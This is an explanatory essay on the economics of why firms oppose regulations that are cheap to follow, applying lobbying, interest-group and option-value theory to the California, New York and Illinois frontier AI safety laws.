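# Why firms oppose regulations that cost little to follow, and what this explains about frontier AI developers

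## Why is it puzzling that a firm fights a rule that is cheap to follow?

Businesses often oppose regulations because following them would be expensive. A power company that has to fit filters to every chimney, for example, faces a bill large enough to explain its lobbying. It is harder to explain why firms also fight rules that require little more than a document, a label or a report, at a cost that is tiny relative to their finances. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have proposed several reasons for this behaviour, but they disagree about which one matters most.

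This question now arises in the regulation of artificial intelligence. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed four bills aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the bills became law. Their main requirement is that developers publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The largest developers were writing such documents before any state required it, but parts of the technology industry still fought the bills. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Illinois legislators faced fierce lobbying from technology companies, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI. It also reports that New York legislators dropped a requirement for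 outside audits after months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced.

### Direct and indirect costs

Direct compliance cost is what a firm spends on staff, tests, paperwork and equipment to follow a rule. Indirect cost is any other loss the firm expects from the rule.

Suppose a city requires restaurants to log the temperature of their refrigerators twice a day. The thermometer and the few minutes a cook spends on the log are direct costs. Then a customer falls ill and sues, the customer's lawyer obtains a log with three days missing, and the restaurant settles for more than it would have paid if no log had existed. The extra money is an indirect cost of the rule, which the restaurant wouldn't have budgeted for. Fines are also indirect costs, since a firm that does everything the rule requires pays none.

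The direct costs of a rule are fairly easy to estimate in advance by listing the tasks it requires and pricing the hours. Indirect costs depend on what courts, regulators, customers and future legislators will do, so they seldom appear in estimates of what a bill will cost. This uncertainty also makes it hard for an outsider to check a firm's claim that a rule will do it enormous indirect harm.

### When opposition pays

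A firm that cares only about money will oppose a rule if

Δp × (C + I − B) > k

where

- Δp is the fall in the rule's chance of passing that the firm's own effort buys
- C is the direct compliance cost, added up over the years the rule would apply
- I is the sum of the indirect costs
- B is whatever the firm gains from the rule
- k is the cost of opposing it, in money, staff time and goodwill.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule would cost a firm $2 million to follow and bring no indirect costs or gains (C = $2 million, I = B = 0). A lobbying campaign costs $1 million and lowers the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points (k = $1 million, Δp = 0.05). The campaign is worth 0.05 × $2 million, or $0.1 million, which is a tenth of what it costs, so the firm doesn't lobby. If the firm also expects $100 million in indirect costs, the campaign is worth 0.05 × $102 million, or $5.1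 million, and the firm fights the rule. With these values of Δp and k, lobbying is worthwhile once the firm's expected net loss from the rule exceeds $20 million, ten times the direct cost of following it.

It is puzzling for a firm to spend more on fighting a rule than it could expect the rule to cost. The firm's revenue does not appear in this inequality. People who find industry opposition odd usually point out that the cost is trivial for so rich a company, but a rich company still has a reason to avoid a small loss if it can do so for less.

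It therefore makes sense for a firm to oppose a cheap rule when opposition is also cheap. If a letter to a legislative committee costs $5,000 of a lawyer's time and lowers the bill's chances by half a percentage point (again, invented numbers), it is worth $10,000 to a firm facing a $2 million rule, so the firm sends it. A firm with unusual influence might also find a larger effort worthwhile. In the example above, though, a $1 million campaign would have to lower the bill's chances by more than 50 percentage points to be worth its cost. Sustained and expensive opposition therefore suggests that I is large, or at least that the firm believes it is.

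B also matters because a developer that already pays for safety testing may gain when the law makes its rivals pay too, and a state law that stops cities from writing their own rules spares everyone it covers the trouble of following different rules in each city. If B is larger than C + I, the bracket is negative, and the firm does better if the rule passes. The inequality doesn't account for managers who oppose regulation on principle, regardless of its cost, or for the fact that firms often lobby together.

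### The four state bills

California's SB 1047 was the earliest of the four and the most demanding. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the technical ability to shut a model down. In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee contrasted the shutdown requirement with the milder approach of the bill's successor. The legislature narrowed SB 1047 through amendments and passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

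Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drew on their recommendations for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Policy analyst Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists its duties. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and they may not retaliate against employees who disclose serious risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per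 violation. The law does not require audits, because lawmakers cut that requirement from an earlier draft. Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the bill's final weeks, stresses that it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was tougher when it passed in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text is close to SB 53, with some additions. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial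 Services and share the cost of running it. The office can write further rules. The act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration has already opened, and the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

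Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It borrows its definitions and thresholds from the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it bars local governments in the state from regulating AI themselves. Like those laws, it requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. It also requires confidential reporting channels for employees, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its main new requirement is a yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as an independent third-party check on whether the developer complies, and the first such mandate in any state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level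 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, that the audit duty begins a year later, and that the penalty caps are the same as in New York.

All three enacted laws are narrow. They define a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they place the heavier duties only on frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The risks they cover are limited to single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, in which a model assists with weapons, engages in criminal conduct unsupervised or escapes its developer's control. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.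 It also states that no existing model has reached the computing threshold. This is hard to reconcile with its own estimate, since the law covers only companies that have trained such a model or started to, and outside estimates had put OpenAI and xAI over the threshold by 2025.

### How small is the direct cost?

Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, had no obvious reason to understate the burden of complying with it. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart summed up the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee.

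The table converts hours into dollars at $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers. This was the highest rate for a compliance task among those that California's economists used for a set of privacy rules, which Rinehart (2025) quoted in an earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* The table then compares the result with $500 million, the lowest revenue a company can have and still count as a large frontier developer.

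| RAISE Act, 2025 draft | Hours | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lowest estimate | 1,070 | $108,000 | 0.02% |
| First year, highest estimate | 2,810 | $283,000 | 0.06% |
| Each later year, lowest | 280 | $28,000 | 0.006% |
| Each later year, highest | 1,600 | $161,000 | 0.03% |

Over ten years, the total is between $0.4 million and $1.7 million before discounting. For Google or Microsoft, whose annual revenues are hundreds of billions of dollars, the first-year cost is about a millionth of revenue.

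These estimates are uncertain. Asking chatbots to act as compliance officers is not an established method, and Rinehart calls estimates of this kind "heroic". The draft that the chatbots read was also stricter than New York's final law, because it included third-party audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Official estimates are not obviously better. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from developers of advanced AI, it expected 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Trade associations replied that this was far too low, and one technology executive estimated the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million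 and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The cost estimates would have to be quite wrong for the puzzle to go away. If contractors did all the work at $395 an hour, the market rate that Rinehart quotes for front-end software engineers, the highest first-year estimate would be $1.1 million, still under a quarter of one percent of $500 million in revenue. To reach even 1% of that revenue, the top figure in the table would have to be too low by a factor of about 18.

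The Future Society, a think tank that wanted the European Union to impose stricter duties, reached a similar order of magnitude when it estimated what the EU's AI Act would cost the makers of general-purpose models. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (December 2023) put the heaviest package then under consideration at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. These are shares of investment in one model, not of company revenue, so they aren't directly comparable with the New York figures. For a $100 million model, the highest estimate comes to $1.34 million. An opponent of one law and a supporter of another therefore both estimated costs that a frontier developer could easily afford.

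The New York estimate omits some direct costs. The final law makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them, and because so few companies would share that expense, it could cost them more than all the paperwork. If the office cost $5 million a year (an invented figure) and five developers split it evenly, each would owe $1 million, more than three times the highest first-year estimate in the table. Developers will also have to pay auditors in Illinois. Because the estimate is made in hours of staff time, it also leaves out the computing power that safety tests use, although Gluck notes that neither the California nor the New York law explicitly requires any particular test.

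The true figure should include only what the firm would not have spent anyway, which lowers it, because much of the work is already under way. New York's legislators wrote in the act itself that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. A developer can meet the duty to produce a transparency report by putting the required facts in its system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill, argued that most AI companies would have to change little, and Brookings reached a similar view of SB 53. For a company like Anthropic, C may therefore be mostly the cost of lawyers checking documents that other staff had already written.

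At the top of the ten-year range, $1.7 million, the same hypothetical five-point drop in the bill's chances is worth about $87,000 to one developer. That would justify some letters and a few trips to Albany, but not a serious campaign, unless the company expected the law to harm it in ways that a count of compliance hours leaves out.

That missing cost could come from five main sources. If a duty is vague, a firm may delay or redesign products while it waits to learn how officials will interpret it. A developer that must follow its published framework loses some of its discretion, the freedom to change its mind without a regulator's consent. A mild law may make it easier for legislators to pass a strict one later. Regulators or plaintiffs can use the documents a firm must write as evidence against it. And a law about catastrophes may lead customers and investors to see the product as dangerous.

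## What does interest-group theory predict about cheap rules?

Interest-group theory, the best-known economic account of the politics of regulation, makes little use of those five losses. It holds that regulation results from organised groups competing for political benefits, and scholars have used it for half a century to explain which rules pass and who fights them. Its predictions about cheap rules depend on which part of the theory one applies. If a rule imposes small, mostly fixed costs on a handful of large companies, different parts of the theory predict that those companies will welcome it, fight it or ignore it.

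### Why an industry might want regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler described regulation as something industries buy from politicians. Governments can lawfully coerce people, which companies can't, and Stigler listed four ways an industry could profit from that power: get a subsidy, keep new competitors out, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or have the government enforce fixed prices. Established firms often prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it.

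An industry can supply the votes, money and campaign workers that politicians need. Voters could punish politicians for doing favours to industry, but each favour costs an individual voter so little that learning about it isn't worth the trouble. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. He treated rules that clearly hurt the industry they cover, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions.

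Stigler's main test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, especially where they carried freight over short distances, because trucks could compete more easily there. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits. Stigler found that limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks and where the average rail journey was longer. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

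The truckers hadn't asked for those limits, but in other cases an industry did seek to be regulated. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner 1974) points out that railways supported the first Interstate Commerce Act because price discrimination was undermining their cartels, and that AT&T wanted states to regulate telephone service to end competition between telephone companies. Other groups also backed these laws, so the cases don't prove that industry was decisive. Posner also questioned the popular idea that industries take over agencies originally set up to restrain them, because it doesn't explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency couldn't stop the legislature from creating it.

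The state AI laws give frontier developers few of the benefits that Stigler thought industries seek from regulation. They contain no subsidy, no fixed price and no licence that would keep newcomers out. Illinois's ban on local AI rules has some benefit for the companies it covers. Apart from that, under Stigler's theory, developers have a reason to support such a law only if it burdens their competitors more than themselves.

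### Why the industry rarely gets everything

Sam Peltzman's 1976 paper *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* revised Stigler's theory. Suppose a politician sets an industry's price, p. Political support, M, rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as consumers pay more. The politician picks the price that maximises M(p, π), where π depends on p. Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a slightly lower price costs the industry almost nothing and wins support from consumers. The politician therefore sets the price below the one the industry wants.

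Similar reasoning applies to safety rules. If voters want legislators to do something about AI, a mild duty wins the legislators some support and costs the companies so little that it should provoke little resistance. The two sides then bargain over how far the duty goes. The RAISE Act's history fits this pattern. New York's legislators gave up outside audits and accepted much lower penalties but still got a law.

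Peltzman later conceded that the theory does not explain well how regulation begins. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, he wrote that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did with the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. They gain influence once the agency exists. He argues that firms resist because they have spent years learning to deal with existing institutions, and a new regime makes that knowledge worthless.

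He saw this himself in 1970–71, while on the staff of President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, when the administration was considering allowing more competition in freight transport. Truckers and their union lobbied hard to keep the existing regulation. The railways and the businesses that shipped goods would have gained from the change but weren't actively lobbying for it, and the proposal failed. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that firms lobby harder to keep benefits they already have than to gain new ones.

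Stock prices offer some evidence that a working relationship with officials is an asset. In 2024 the Supreme Court weakened federal agencies by overruling *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats* (Lowry and Volkova, 2024) found that the shares of firms that had lobbied those agencies reacted worse to the ruling than other firms' shares. Frontier developers had no American regulator of their own before the state laws, so they had less of this kind of asset to lose than the truckers did.

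### Who finds it worthwhile to organise

Firms can free-ride on lobbying, which means benefiting from it without paying for it. If one restaurant pays for a campaign that defeats a bill, every other restaurant escapes the bill too. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which is about this problem, argues that a member of a group will pay for a shared benefit alone only if that member's own share is worth more than the entire cost. This is much more likely in a small group than in a large one.

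Suppose a rule would cost 30,000 restaurants $1,000 each, or $30 million in total, and a $1 million campaign would lower its chance of passing by five percentage points. The campaign is worth $1.5 million to the restaurants together but only $50 to each, so each would rather let someone else pay. If the same $30 million fell on five companies instead, the campaign would be worth $300,000 to each. None would fund it alone, but they could agree to pay $200,000 each, and the others would notice if one didn't pay.

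Stigler made a similar conjecture, that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. Consistent with this, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, combined data on American mergers between 1999 and 2017 with lobbying records and found large, lasting increases in lobbying by both individual firms and trade associations after mergers. The result doesn't isolate Olson's mechanism, because a merger leaves fewer firms to share the cost of lobbying but also creates a bigger company that may have more at stake.

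Frontier developers are about as easy to organise as an industry can be, since Brookings counted only five to eight companies under SB 53. But compliance costs are too small to give them a reason to organise. The previous section's highest estimate of the cost of the RAISE Act's 2025 draft was $1.7 million per developer over ten years, or $13.6 million for eight developers. Even if every developer contributed, a $1 million campaign that lowered the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points would save them an expected $680,000, which is less than the campaign would cost.

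In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread across many.

| | A few bear the costs | Many bear the costs |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics: organised sides fight each other, like unions and employers over labour law | Client politics: the winners lobby and the losers barely notice, as with occupational licensing |
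| **Many benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: those who pay resist, and the rule needs someone to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety | Majoritarian politics: interest groups matter less, as with Social Security |

A law against AI catastrophes would benefit nearly everyone, while a few companies would pay for it. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, and he expected the companies to resist and the bill to depend on a determined sponsor, such as Scott Wiener or Alex Bores. However, Wilson's grid classifies costs by how they are shared, not by how large they are. A cost of $100,000 a year is concentrated if five companies pay it, but it is too small to worry any of them.

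Wilson's grid therefore predicts opposition, and Olson's logic implies that it is feasible, but the small stakes suggest that nobody will bother. Under Stigler's theory, the developers might even support the rules. Which prediction is right depends on how much the developers expect to lose beyond the direct cost, and on whether their competitors have to pay as well.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs."

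Suppose a rule costs every firm in a market $2 million a year. The market has one large firm and ten small firms that each have $20 million in sales and $1 million in profit. The rule makes the small firms unprofitable, so they close. If the large firm picks up a quarter of their combined $200 million in sales and earns a 10% profit on those sales, it gains $5 million a year from a rule that costs it $2 million. B then exceeds C in the earlier inequality, and the firm should lobby for the rule.

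Macedoni and Weinberger cite the American tobacco law of 2009 as a real example. It put the manufacture and marketing of tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration and imposed costly requirements for testing, reporting and advertising. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and dominated the market, supported it. Smaller cigarette makers such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

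The same economists worked out when this strategy pays. In the model from Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 draft of *Lobbying for Regulations*, firms differ in productivity and each must cover a fixed cost, F, to stay in the market. Let s be a firm's sales divided by those of the smallest firm that can survive. In the simplest case, where every firm's product does the same harm per unit, the firm's profit is

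π = F × (s − 1)

A rule that raises F closes the weakest firms, and the survivors take over their customers. Each survivor pays the same extra fixed cost, but large firms collect more of the new sales. A slightly stricter rule raises a firm's profit if

s > κ / (κ − σ + 1)

where σ measures how readily customers switch between products and κ is higher when firms are more alike in productivity. If σ = 4 and κ = 4.5, for example, a firm gains if its sales are more than three times those of the smallest survivor. The right-hand side also happens to equal the average of s across all surviving firms, so in this model firms with above-average sales want stricter rules and the rest don't. If a rule raises only the cost of each unit, like a tax on each packet of cigarettes, profits don't change and no firm has a reason to lobby for it.

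In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) tested the model using the lobbying reports that American companies must file. These reports list the subject but often omit which side the company took, so the economists sorted a sample by hand and trained software to do the same for more than 20,000 reports. Among firms with the same amount of capital, one at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than one at the 25th. The link was strongest in concentrated industries, and it remained after they accounted for firms' desire to shape the details of a rule, advertise quality or improve their reputation. At a given size, firms with a lot of physical capital and debt tended to oppose regulation, probably because they find it expensive to adapt.

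The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size. In the 2024 draft, the software classified about 97% of the reports that took a side as supporting regulation, compared with 79% of those the economists had sorted by hand. That draft also found a far weaker link between company size and support. Without adjusting for capital, a tenfold increase in sales raised the likelihood of support by only about a third of a percentage point. The result evidently depends a good deal on how one reads terse disclosure forms. Companies may also be more willing to put support on record than opposition.

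Raising rivals' costs works only if compliance is cheaper for large firms, relative to their size. Trebbi and Zhang (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tested this using a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then estimated the share of each workplace's wage bill spent on such tasks. The average firm spent 1.34%. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and fell beyond that. Large workplaces therefore have economies of scale, but the smallest ones also spend proportionally little, partly because many rules are less strict for them and partly because they can hope to escape regulators' notice.

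Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, reached a different result for small firms. Using federal agencies' estimates of what it would cost to comply with major rules, including equipment, Singla put the average cost per employee at $9,093 for small firms and $5,246 for large ones. Trebbi and Zhang instead counted wages that employers paid, so their data leave out equipment and show no cost for a small firm that ignores a rule. Neither dataset includes anything much like a safety framework for AI models, but in both, large companies have an advantage over medium-sized ones.

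### How exemptions for small firms change the calculation

A revenue threshold like the $500 million in the three state AI laws prevents large firms from profiting by raising their rivals' costs. Suppose the legislature in the example above exempts firms with sales under $100 million. The ten small firms stay open, and the large firm pays $2 million without gaining any customers. It may even lose market share, because its rivals can spend the money they save on competing with it.

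The covered companies are also unlikely to use the rules to drive each other out of business, because the direct cost is far too small to close any of them. A company that already does the required work could still gain some advantage over a competitor that doesn't, which may be part of why some developers backed the bills.

Singla's evidence on exemptions comes from comments that firms submitted on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2018. Software classified each comment by a listed company as supporting or opposing the rule. Large firms opposed rules 64.5% of the time when the rules affected only large firms, and supported them 81.0% of the time when the rules also affected small firms. Rules that spare small firms may differ in other ways, such as being harsher, so Singla also compared firms commenting on the same rule. Support rose with a firm's size, and this pattern was stronger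 for rules that cost small firms relatively more, which makes it less likely that harshness alone explains the gap. However, the comments mostly concern industrial regulation, and firms that comment probably care more than firms that don't.

Legislators still have good political reasons to exempt small firms, which are numerous and tend to receive generous political treatment. Stigler noted that when the federal government restricted oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. A revenue threshold in an AI bill keeps hundreds of start-ups from having a direct reason to fight it, but also removes the most obvious reason for the largest developers to support it. The threshold also doesn't win over every exempt company, since a firm with $400 million in revenue and ambitious investors may expect to exceed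 it within a year.

### Why so little money can be enough

In *The Purchase of Politicians* (1972), the economist Gordon Tullock asked why interest groups spend so little on politics compared with the value of the favours they receive. A single American farm bill provides billions of dollars, while all the country's corporate political action committees, which collect political donations, have together given candidates a few hundred million dollars per election cycle. If politicians sold favours for close to what they are worth, companies would be spending far more.

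In *The Political Power of Firms*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2025) tried to add up everything S&P 500 companies put into politics in 2015–16. They counted campaign contributions, lobbying, politically motivated charity, the estimated value of employees' votes and the value of hiring former officials. The total averaged about 0.05% of revenue. The median was $2.6 million and the mean $7 million, compared with median chief executive pay of $9.9 million. Such companies typically spend 5% to 10% of revenue on research or on marketing. Bombardini and Trebbi couldn't include anonymous political spending or public advocacy campaigns, so the true figures are higher.

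These numbers help explain why a company might sensibly oppose a rule that costs it very little. A company with $100 billion in revenue that devoted only a tenth of the average share to politics would still spend $5 million a year on it. It already employs lobbyists who know the legislators, so adding one more bill to their list costs little. Spending $10,000 on a lobbyist's time makes sense if it lowers the chance of a $1.7 million rule by even one percentage point.

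The calculation is less favourable for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold. If it spent the average share of revenue on political activity, it would have $250,000 a year for all of it, which is less than the highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with the RAISE Act. It may also have no lobbyists in Albany. Most firms don't lobby, and Benjamin Egerod argues that a lack of information stops them, according to a summary on ProMarket's *Lobbying* page.

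Research on lobbying suggests that small changes in the odds of a policy outcome can be valuable. Bombardini and Trebbi cite a 2016 study of energy policy by Karam Kang, in which lobbying changed outcomes only slightly but still earned companies substantial returns. They also cite a 2015 study by Pat Akey of close special elections to Congress, in which the shares of companies that had donated to the winner returned about 3% more than those of companies that had donated to the loser. For a $10 billion company that would be $300 million, while its political action committee can give a candidate only $5,000 per election. The $300 million can't be treated as the return on the $5,000, because the donors probably had other ties to the candidates. But friendly legislators seem to be worth much more to companies than it costs to stay on good terms with them.

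Written comments cost even less. *Comments that Count*, a study of listed companies' letters about governance rules proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that these letters were more likely than others to be cited in the final rule and to lead to material changes in the direction the company wanted. If a company's letter helped win a change that favoured management, its share price tended to fall when the final rule was released. Investors apparently thought that the executives had gained at shareholders' expense. Some opposition to cheap rules may also come from executives pursuing their own interests, which an estimate of the rule's cost to the company would not include.

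Companies can also exert pressure without spending anything. Bombardini and Trebbi point out that a company can threaten to fund a legislator's opponent in the next primary. If the legislator believes the threat and drops the bill, the company never has to pay, so there is no spending to record. Low spending against a bill is therefore weak evidence that companies didn't mind it.

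## How can uncertainty about a rule cost more than the rule?

A firm can lose money when it can't tell what a rule will require, which is one of the indirect losses that interest-group theory leaves out. A restaurant owner who doesn't know whether a new fire code will allow gas stoves may put off refitting the kitchen and lose a year of extra sales, even if the code turns out to cost nothing to follow.

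Economists analyse this kind of delay by comparing an investment to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at a set price. Option value is the value of being able to wait for information before making an irreversible choice. A vague rule can make waiting worthwhile, and can also reduce the value of the investment itself.

### The value of waiting

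Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a paper published in revised form in 1983, asked when a firm should commit to a project that it can't undo, given that news about the project keeps arriving. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, showed that the firm should invest now only if

cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × expected size of the mistake

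A project can therefore be profitable on average but not yet worth starting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this reasoning into a general theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

Suppose a company can spend 100 on a new product that will pay 150, for a profit of 50. Then the legislature passes an ambiguous rule. If officials read it leniently, the product still pays 150. If they read it strictly, the company has to remove the most popular features and the product pays only 70. The two readings are equally likely, and officials will announce their choice in a year. If the company invests now, the project is worth

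0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 70 − 100 = 10

If the company waits, it can invest after a lenient reading and drop the project after a strict one. With interest at 10%, a profit made a year from now is worth 1.1 times less today, so waiting is worth

0.5 × (150 − 100) / 1.1 = 22.7

Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. If the company waited a year and then invested regardless of what the officials decided, the project would be worth 10 / 1.1, or 9.1, so the delay costs 0.9. But waiting lets the company avoid a 50% chance of losing 30, which is worth 15 / 1.1, or 13.6, far more than the 0.9 lost by delaying. With these payoffs, waiting is better whenever the chance of a strict reading is above about 13%, so even modest doubt about the rule can delay a good project.

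The ambiguous rule costs the company 27.3, the difference between 50 and 22.7. If competitors would take the market during the year's delay, the company has to invest at once, and the rule costs it 40. Neither figure includes spending on compliance. If the amounts are in millions of dollars, both losses exceed the $20 million at which the hypothetical $1 million lobbying campaign became worthwhile.

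Waiting also has a high value in more realistic models. In McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), a project's costs and benefits both change unpredictably. Under plausible assumptions, the firm does best to wait until the benefits are about twice the costs.

### Delay is not the same as harm

Most of the loss in the example comes from the chance that the rule is strict, not from the year of doubt. If officials announced their reading on the day the rule passed, the company would still have had an even chance of making 50 or nothing before that day, which is worth 25. The rule would therefore cost it 25 even without a wait. The year of doubt adds only 2.3 to the loss of a company that can wait, but 15 to the loss of one that can't. When a company that can easily wait complains about uncertainty, it may mainly be worried that officials will choose the strict reading.

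Uncertainty can even benefit a firm. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a widget factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. Building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. If the price were certain to stay at $100, the owner would build at once and make $300. The uncertainty delays the factory but leaves its owner $86 better off, because the owner gains if the price rises and can avoid a loss by not building if it falls.

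The same would be true of a rule that could either help or hurt the company. Suppose the rule raises the product's payoff to 230 if it reassures customers and lowers it to 70 if it scares them, so the average stays at 150. Waiting is then worth 59.1, more than the original 50. The table compares this case with the others.

| What the company faces | Invest now | Wait a year | Change from 50, if it can wait | Change from 50, if it can't |
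|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule: pays 150 | 50 | 45.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague rule: pays 150 or 70 | 10 | 22.7 | −27.3 | −40 |
| Rule that could help or hurt: pays 230 or 70 | 50 | 59.1 | +9.1 | 0 |
| Clear, mild rule: pays 145 | 45 | 40.9 | −5 | −5 |

Uncertainty, then, gives a firm that cares only about expected profit a reason to oppose a rule only if the rule mainly adds bad outcomes or if waiting is expensive. Bernanke showed that only possible bad news affects the decision to delay, because good news would merely confirm a decision to invest. But whether the firm is worse off overall also depends on the good outcomes.

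How soon the uncertainty will end also matters. Bernanke pointed out that uncertainty affects the decision to invest only if it will be resolved soon, since otherwise waiting would bring no useful information. If the company in the example had to wait ten years for a court to interpret the rule, waiting would be worth only 9.6, less than the 10 it gets from investing now, so it would accept the risk and invest. An outsider who saw the product launch on schedule might conclude that the rule had done no harm, although it had cost the company 40.

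*Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, by the economists Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf, gives another reason to doubt that policy uncertainty always delays investment. Prices move constantly, but tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then jump, and Hassett and Metcalf show that the usual argument for waiting doesn't apply to such jumps. Regulations also tend to change in jumps, so a firm that expects a lenient rule to end soon may hurry to invest while it lasts.

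### Can a frontier developer wait?

Stokey (2016), in *Wait and See*, found that the best response to uncertainty about future policy always includes some delay, provided no one else can take the investment opportunity. A landowner, for example, can leave a plot empty for a year and still build on it afterwards. But a firm may have to invest quickly to get ahead of competitors, as Pindyck noted.

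Several frontier developers are building similar products, and a model that leads the market today may look ordinary in six months. If a vague rule makes a release risky, a developer that holds back may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Waiting would cost each developer less if they all waited, but they can't easily arrange this, and a foreign or exempt competitor would have no reason to join them. Frontier developers are therefore closer to the company that loses 40 than to the one that loses 27.3. This also makes a lack of visible delays in AI releases poor evidence that uncertainty costs developers little.

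Frontier AI developers can reverse some investments more easily than others. A developer can't recover the electricity and computer time spent training a model, but if the model runs on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model when officials explain what a rule means. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. Option-value theory therefore predicts that vague rules about releasing models will worry developers of open-weight models most.

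### Clear rules and long fights

A clear rule can make the future more predictable. Suppose the company in the example already faces the ambiguous rule, and the legislature offers to replace it with a clear one that reduces the payoff from 150 to 145. The company would then be sure of a profit of 45, compared with 22.7 at best under the ambiguous rule. It should support the clear rule if it trusts the legislature not to add stricter duties later.

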